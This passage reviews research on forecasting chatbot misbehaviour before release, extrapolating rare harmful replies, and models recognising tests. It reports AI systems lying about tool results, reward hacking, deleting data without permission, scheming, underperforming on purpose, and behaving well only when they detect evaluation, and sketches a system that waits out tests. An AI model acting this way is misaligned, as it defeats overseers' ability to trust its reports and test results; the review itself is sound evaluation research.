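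Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps to make such findings reliable. Evaluators should first decide which claim they want to check, then read some transcripts, write precise rules for recognising the behaviour, and compare the AI judge's labels with human labels on new examples. The human check matters because AI judges make many mistakes. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks in the airline benchmark as faulty, and the researchers agreed with only 23 of those judgements.

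The next step is to count how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed attempts. If agents cheat only in attempts that fail anyway, the cheating hasn't raised the score. But a behaviour that is much more common in failed attempts may not cause the failures, since a difficult task could lead to both. To find out, evaluators have to change something and rerun the test. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research group, did this after finding that a cybersecurity test lacked some software packages that agents needed. Performance rose by 10% once they installed the packages.

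## Can misbehaviour after release be forecast before it?

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer wants to know how often it will harass someone, help with a crime or lie about its own work. Most safety tests can't measure this, because evaluators choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke the company's harassment policy on 21% of one such set of prompts, but in only 0.063% of its replies to real users, about 330 times less often. For sexual content the ratio was about 60, so no single ratio converts test rates into rates in real use.

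In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct approach at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies to forecast how it would behave after release. Once the model was released, they compared these forecasts with what it did in real conversations.

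### Replaying conversations with a new model

The procedure starts with a uniform sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. For each message, the researchers delete everything that follows it in the conversation. The new model writes the next reply, and GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with a fixed instruction for each. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way.

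The forecast for GPT-5.4 was the share of its replies that were flagged when it responded in conversations that users had had with GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 was the model it replaced. The outcome was the share of GPT-5.4's own replies that were flagged after release.

The inputs come from the same kind of users who will later talk to the new model, which greatly reduces distribution shift, and nobody has to guess which prompts will cause trouble. The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or where the conversation would go next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

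The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of its 20 categories of misbehaviour are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done. The sample covers ordinary consumer chat and excludes business customers, software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files.

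Only the GPT-5.4 forecast came before anyone on the team had seen the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered it publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new forecast on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main results use this later forecast, which was blind to the outcomes but not quite pre-release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

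### How close the forecasts came

The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the observed rate, which is impressive for rates of a few cases per 100,000 replies.

The correlation is less informative than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in a test, so any forecast that put the categories in roughly the right order would correlate well with the outcome. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast has a correlation of 0.88 with the outcome, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

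It is harder to forecast which rates will rise and which will fall. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16 of 27.

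Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. No model had produced any violations on those prompts, so the test gave a tie each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is correct on 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts on 7 of 10, too small a sample to settle much. But the ties also show that the simulation has an advantage, because it doesn't depend on an evaluator having found prompts that still cause failures.

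The simulation may predict the direction of change between two models better than it predicts each model's rate of misbehaviour, because the direction comes from comparing a simulation of one model with a simulation of the other. If the set-up makes both models look 40% less abusive than they are, the comparison still shows correctly which one is more abusive.

### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

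The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
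| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The method's clearest success was in forecasting lying about tools (misstating or inventing what a tool returned). The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast was within 5% of the observed rate. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was far below GPT-5.2's rate, but the observed rate was three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

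They had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. To test it, they scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies among N with the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −(1/N) [K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

A lower loss means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

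This average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would have made it favour the simulation, while leaving out lying about tools would have greatly increased the no-change forecast's lead. So the result is weak evidence that the simulation is worse than assuming no change, but the study doesn't show that it is better.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of those 11 categories, compared with 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. This comparison favours the simulation because it selects the cases in which assuming no change is badly wrong, and a developer doesn't know in advance which cases those are.

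The simulation beat rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they caution against treating the result as confirmatory. Both of their corrections made the simulation look worse, which counts in the study's favour. One fixed a copying error that had given GPT-5.2 a rate of 74 for fabricated facts instead of 267.7.

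A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and the GPT-5.4 forecast was too low in 8 of the 11 disallowed-content categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. In this category, the original estimate was more accurate than the revised one.

### Simulated environment or changed conversations?

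A forecast of this kind can be wrong because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions under which the model really runs. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied in its own users' conversations. Its result, r(5.4→5.4), splits the total error in two:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

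The ratio r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) measures the error from the input mix, because its two terms share the same model and simulated environment and differ only in the conversations. In r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4), the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the environment.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this.

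This is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software but can't know what people will ask next month. But the mix of inputs still matters. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations might have worked better than sampling a long period. They also warn against relying on their results when a model's new abilities lead people to use it in new ways.

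Agents are harder to simulate because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then asked a third language model to tell a real continuation of the session from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had all of them.

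Fooling a judge doesn't prove that a simulation's misbehaviour rates will match those in real use, but later results provide some evidence that they do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model took more serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, than GPT-5.5 in a simulation of internal coding work. Monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

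The record of chat forecasts since the study is less complete. OpenAI resampled GPT-5.4 conversations to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, but by the next release it had changed the simulation so much that it judged a fair comparison with the outcome infeasible. A forecast can be checked only if the measurement procedure stays fixed until the outcome is known. OpenAI did measure the environment error for GPT-5.5 by replaying that model's own conversations, and found a median factor of 1.5. This measurement is useful because a developer can make it before releasing the next model.

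### Does the simulation look like a test?

A model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 recognised evaluations. They gave each complete transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. They also used one monitor to search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and another to search for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored.

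| Source of transcripts | Classed as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming is the covert pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend, and reward hacking is getting a good mark without doing the task properly. On two private OpenAI benchmarks, the model classed 98.9% and 99.5% of transcripts as evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that it mistook for evaluations came from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

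The simulation is much closer to real use than the traditional tests. But the classification rate measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it did the task, as the zeros for SWE-bench and AIME illustrate.

GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations in this experiment. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model started, and the change of style could be a clue that it is being tested. OpenAI found very little reasoning about grading or monitoring in its simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this may not be a serious problem so far.

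### A developer grading its own models

OpenAI employees wrote the forecasts, built the graders, chose the categories and measured the outcomes, all for OpenAI's models. They registered the forecasts publicly, which limits how much they could adjust them afterwards. But registration doesn't correct the grader's errors, and the same grader was used for both the forecast and the outcome. If that grader, GPT-5 Thinking, misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured outcome perfectly even though both are half the true rate. The study therefore validates a forecast of the grader's verdicts. The researchers had checked the graders in earlier work, and they note that detecting deception often depends on a model's reasoning staying readable.

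Outsiders can't repeat the main study because its conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had three newer models each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

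Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average WildChat error in the conduct categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. With an error this large, an auditor could still tell a problem that affects one reply in 500 from one that affects one in 50,000, but could rarely tell which of two similar models is safer. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since it consists of ChatGPT conversations.

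In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan had earlier proposed a more independent arrangement, in which a regulator devises new tests, the developer forecasts its model's results without running the tests, and the regulator compares the forecasts with the results. A developer that forecasts poorly might then have to test more or accept closer monitoring. Chan suggests requiring forecasters to beat some reference group. This resembles the comparison in which the simulation did not predict better than the previous model's rates. He also warns that penalizing underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to overestimate everything.

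### What zero failures can establish

The behaviours in the study happen often enough to count. Some failures would be serious even if they happened only a few times a year, and a simulation might contain none of them. Suppose a model fails independently in each conversation with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, set this chance to 5%:

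(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

At this confidence level, a million conversations without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 per million. A rate just below that would still produce nearly 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. It would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations, but a developer who simulated a million would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would have to simulate about 30 million.

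The 3/n bound also assumes that the test conversations are independent, that they come from the same distribution as real use, and that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If 1,000 prompts are rewordings of ten scenarios, the effective n may be closer to ten than to 1,000. If real users do something that no test prompt includes, the bound doesn't apply to it. In a note added to the Astra system card, OpenAI likewise cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

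Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their automated audit would notice any that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. With an allowance for up to ten new kinds, this gives a detection threshold of 2.9 per 100,000. They found nothing new, but a behaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies. The evidence that the audit is this sensitive is also thin. It consists of one successful audit, run after the release, which picked out calculator hacking from a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared.

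A developer can find rare failures more efficiently than by uniform sampling if it knows which kinds of conversation produce them. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure happens only in one kind of conversation, which makes up 0.1% of traffic, and occurs in one in 10,000 of those. A million simulated conversations of that kind would contain about 100 failures, and multiplying their failure rate by 0.001 would give the overall rate. Williams and colleagues propose this as future work, though it can't reveal failures in other kinds of conversation.

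### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Prompts that cause no failures in a test may still differ in how likely they are to cause one. A model's replies vary from run to run, so a prompt that gets a safe reply in the test might get a harmful one once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful reply the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of prompts and use the highest values to forecast the maximum in a much larger set.

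Their method first transforms each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0

The score that only one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a. The method finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the sample, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the resulting score back into a probability.

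In a made-up example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. The value of −ln p has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of two-thirds. On a straight line, it falls by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in n:

| One prompt in | −ln p | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
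| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have shown few or no failures from the most dangerous prompts. The forecast is that a user who finds the worst of 100,000 prompts will make the system fail about once in eight tries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, and the tail of one type, the Gumbel, has this straight-line form. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation scores belong to this type. They argue by analogy with the regular fall in a language model's prediction error as training increases, since drawing more prompts is a little like searching harder for a bad one.

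### How accurate the extrapolation was

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions and had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each, designed to get an answer. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate from the probabilities a model assigns to each word. Then they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

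The tail method's average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. That is a large error, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and a comparison method missed by a factor of about 250. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecasts depended on ordinary prompts as much as on extreme ones. They were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

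The tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. Given the large average error, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. With 1,000 prompts, the average error fell to a factor of about 22.

The method did better at forecasting what share of prompts would be dangerous, meaning that their elicitation probability would be above some threshold, such as 50%. These prompts were too rare to expect even one in the sample. The tests measured the probability of a key word in the harmful answer. The method's average error was a factor of about 6 with 1,000 prompts, while the bell-curve method was off by a factor of about 10,000.

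Harmful replies can take many forms, so a smaller experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word rather than for one specific answer. The extremes followed a straight line in many cases but not all. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour without an attacker. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those used to make a model a sales or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts for the worst instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no instructions in the sample had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a forecast is most needed, they were off by 14 points, compared with 18 for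 the bell-curve method. The model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

### When the line stops being straight

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments, since one generator wrote both sets, but real attackers change their methods when they learn what works. Suppose somebody discovers a trick that nearly always succeeds, and one prompt in 100,000 comes to use it. A sample of 1,000 earlier prompts would contain no example of the trick, so the ten highest scores would not reflect it.

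The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a model has two unrelated ways of failing, the more common one determines the fitted line, but a rarer one that causes failure more reliably may dominate among a million prompts. Extreme value theory applies to the far tail, which a sample of 1,000 prompts may not reach. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which prompts were sampled.

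They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six, which they consider feasible with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because no experiment has checked it and a different kind of failure is more likely to dominate over a longer range. The probabilities are also hard to measure. With 100 replies per prompt, an evaluator can't tell a probability of one in 10,000 from zero, which is one reason some researchers try to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a network's internals instead.

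Replayed conversations would be a natural source of prompts for this method because they come from real use. Williams and colleagues cite the method as one way they could extend their simulation to rare failures, but they haven't tried it. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and refitting the line as conversations arrive. If users started asking for something new, their prompts would enter the data, and the developer might see the highest probabilities rise before the first serious failure.

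## What if the system can tell it is being tested?

The forecasts in the previous section assume that a model would reply to the same conversation in the same way during a test and in real use. A model that recognises tests may reply differently. Researchers usually call this recognition "evaluation awareness", but "evaluation recognition" is a safer term because it doesn't imply consciousness. It means only that a system treats a situation as a test, whether or not it says so.

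A model that recognises a test may behave differently in testing and in use, even on an identical task, because the signs of a test affect its behaviour. This is a different problem from distribution shift. If an office sends a model more handwritten receipts than the test contained, the evaluator can add handwritten receipts to the test. Adding tasks doesn't help with evaluation recognition if each new task has the same signs of a test.

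### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a measure of this effect. Take a task x and a behaviour that an evaluator can score from 0 to 1, such as refusing a harmful request. Let P_T(x) be the model's average score when the task comes in test-like contexts, and P_D(x) its average score in contexts like ordinary use. A context includes the standing instructions, the tools, the wording and the formatting. The Evaluation Differential is

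ED(x) = P_T(x) − P_D(x)

The differential for a whole test is the average over its tasks. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could have a large one for deception and none for arithmetic. Graders must also give the same reply the same mark in both contexts. Otherwise, a grader that was harsher on test transcripts would create a differential even if the model behaved the same way in both.

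A differential shows that behaviour differs between two sets of contexts, but finding out why takes further experiments. The system need not have recognised a test. For example, the 24-point gap in sycophancy between questions and other prompts is also a differential, but it depends on the user's wording, and there is no test to recognise.

You can't calculate the differential from a pooled score. Suppose half of the scored sessions are test-like and half are like ordinary use. A model that scores 1 in tests and 0 in use has the same pooled score, ½, as a model that scores ½ in both, but the first model's differential is 1 and the second's is 0. Averaging over more runs doesn't help, because the two pooled scores are still equal.

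Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting the two halves separately. However, most benchmarks include no sessions from ordinary use, so they measure P_T but not P_D.

### Which claims survive

How much a differential matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the test.

| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of a differential |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can delete files without permission | Still true under the test's conditions, but says nothing about how often it happens in use |
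| Bound | The model deletes files no more often in use than in the test | Holds if there is evidence that the test makes deletion more likely |
| Prevalence | The model deletes files in 2% of sessions | The test no longer supports 2% as an estimate for real use |
| Threshold | The model schemes in at most 10% of sessions | May be false even if the test result is well below 10% |

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the last row with a hypothetical example. A test finds scheming in 5% of runs, and a developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, because the model schemes less when it recognises a test. Then

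P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The test result was half the permitted rate, τ, but the true rate is two and a half times τ. The claim fails whenever ED is less than P_T − τ, which is −5 points in this example. The numbers are hypothetical.

Completing a task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the model might have held back. Researchers have induced language models to underperform on chosen tests without losing their general abilities.

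Sometimes nobody can estimate the differential. An outside auditor may lack the access or budget, or the task may exist only as a test, as in a programming competition, so there is no ordinary use to compare it with. In these cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the claim as weakened until someone finds better evidence.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluators can ask a model whether it is being tested, search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or examine its internal activity. These methods give widely different results. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the same model had worked out which web-research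 benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

Test recognition is harder to detect when the model never mentions it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into sentences. Anthropic trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured much of the information in the activation.

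The descriptions showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, though it never said so in the coding test. The rate was under 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes include details that weren't in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The large difference between tests and real conversations is more informative than the exact percentages.

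A simpler method is a linear probe, which scores a network's activations along a single direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six open-weight models, the probe could distinguish real chat messages from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But its scores hardly predicted which questions would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

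The probe may be detecting the format of the prompt rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. This is a serious objection to any comparison of benchmark questions with casual chat, including the one by Heidari and colleagues.

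Remarks about tests are also hard to count. In most of their analysis, Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade replies from 0 to 3, choosing the lower grade when in doubt. It graded roughly 3% to 6% of replies from the fully or partly trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model, as showing at least weak signs of recognition. When it graded the same replies from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% scored above zero. Rates from different developers are therefore comparable only if the graders and instructions match.

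### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently between models. Recognition rates alone are therefore weak evidence of how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use.

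In the best-known experiments on this question, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme. Covert behaviour in their tests fell, but the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested. When the researchers suppressed remarks about evaluation in the models' reasoning, covert behaviour increased, and when they inserted such remarks, it decreased.

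The models' recognition that they are being tested therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent improvement. But a test without these remarks still differs from ordinary use in many ways, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, so the experiments don't show how often models scheme there. Training against scheming isn't the only cause of the remarks, since according to Heidari and colleagues they also became much more common after training that aimed only to improve the models' abilities.

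The evidence on other behaviours is mixed. Heidari and colleagues describe one study in which saying that it was being tested made Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, refuse more requests. In another, researchers inserted similar statements into the reasoning of several open-weight models and found little effect on benchmark results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. The effect can go either way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may also comply more readily if nothing seems to be at stake.

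Some of the disagreement may come from what a model takes the test to measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it treated a prompt as a test of its ability than when it treated it as a test of safety.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a similar finding from an OpenAI study that came close to directly measuring the difference between models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions in Codex. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, so the test made them look less safe than they were. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to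 23.5% of real sessions.

When the model correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it wrongly inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it respected warnings 22.8% of the time, perhaps because a warning can look like a planted instruction. The tests were only approximately matched to real sessions, and the tasks that led models to guess wrongly may have been harder in other ways. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that recognising a test always improves behaviour. If an evaluator is wrong about the direction of the effect, a bound that relies on it is useless.

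A small experiment on two Anthropic models helps separate recognising a test from reacting to it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran both models on a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Since the line told both models about the test, a difference in their ability to spot it can't easily explain the result. The experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

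Older models also behave differently when a prompt suggests they are being monitored. Researchers in India told ten language models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, to follow a rule that conflicted with some value, such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the rate at which the models followed the rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between prompts that suggested monitoring and prompts that ruled it out. The size of the change also depended on the value at stake, though the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of each rule's wording.

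### What the system cards measure

Developers now report test recognition in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more verbal recognition than in earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also estimates how often recognition influenced the model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated safety audit, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means recognition appeared to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

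cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no indication of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair. If recognition influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, it could have made the model look much safer, somewhat less safe, or about the same on average.

Anthropic estimated how recognising a test affected the behaviour of some earlier models by inhibiting the internal representations linked to that recognition. The Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that this inhibition modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, describes a similar pattern in its digest of the Mythos Preview system card, with little effect on deception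 or power-seeking.

These increases suggest that the models may help with misuse more often in real use than in the tests. But according to its system card, assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 detects misuse. In that case, inhibiting the representations would remove a safeguard that also works with real users. Checking how often these representations are active when real users attempt misuse would help decide between the two explanations.

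Evaluators have sometimes given up on a test because the model recognised it. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model often remarked that they were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

### Why realistic tests may not be enough

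One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that the amount of information a model has about whether it is being tested limits how far its behaviour can differ between tests and use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tests and 25% of real sessions. An observer who sees an equal mix of the two could guess "real" whenever the model misbehaves and "test" otherwise. The guess would be right in 25% of real sessions and 95% of tests, or 60% overall. In general, a behavioural gap of g allows an observer to be right with probability (1 + g)/2. If the best possible detector, using everything the model can see, is right with probability a, the gap can't be larger than

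|P_T − P_D| ≤ 2a − 1

If the detector can do no better than guess (a = 0.5), no gap is possible. At a = 0.8, the gap could be as large as 60 points. At a = 0.505, it could be at most 1 point, but 1 point more misbehaviour still means 10,000 more bad sessions per million. Asking a model to identify tests doesn't establish the value of a, because a better detector might find clues that the model missed or didn't report.

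Some safety researchers argue that making tests more realistic can't remove every clue that they are tests. An evaluator who doesn't yet trust a system has to test it where it can't do much damage. A useful deployment has to give the system some power to affect the world, and therefore to cause harm, so the system could tell the two apart by how much harm it is able to do.

A system with harmful aims could pass behavioural tests without recognising every one. It could behave well by default and misbehave only in a situation that no evaluator could safely have built. If it mistook real use for a test, it would lose little, since it could wait for a clearer case. Across a billion sessions, at least one may look more convincingly real than anything in a test suite. Evaluators could build a mock deployment and check whether behaviour changes there, but the system might recognise that as a test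 too.

Suppose a system would misbehave whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity to do so. If it didn't misbehave in 3,000 independent tests, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one test in 1,000 fooled it. The tests would put no upper limit on how often it would misbehave when the opportunity was real.

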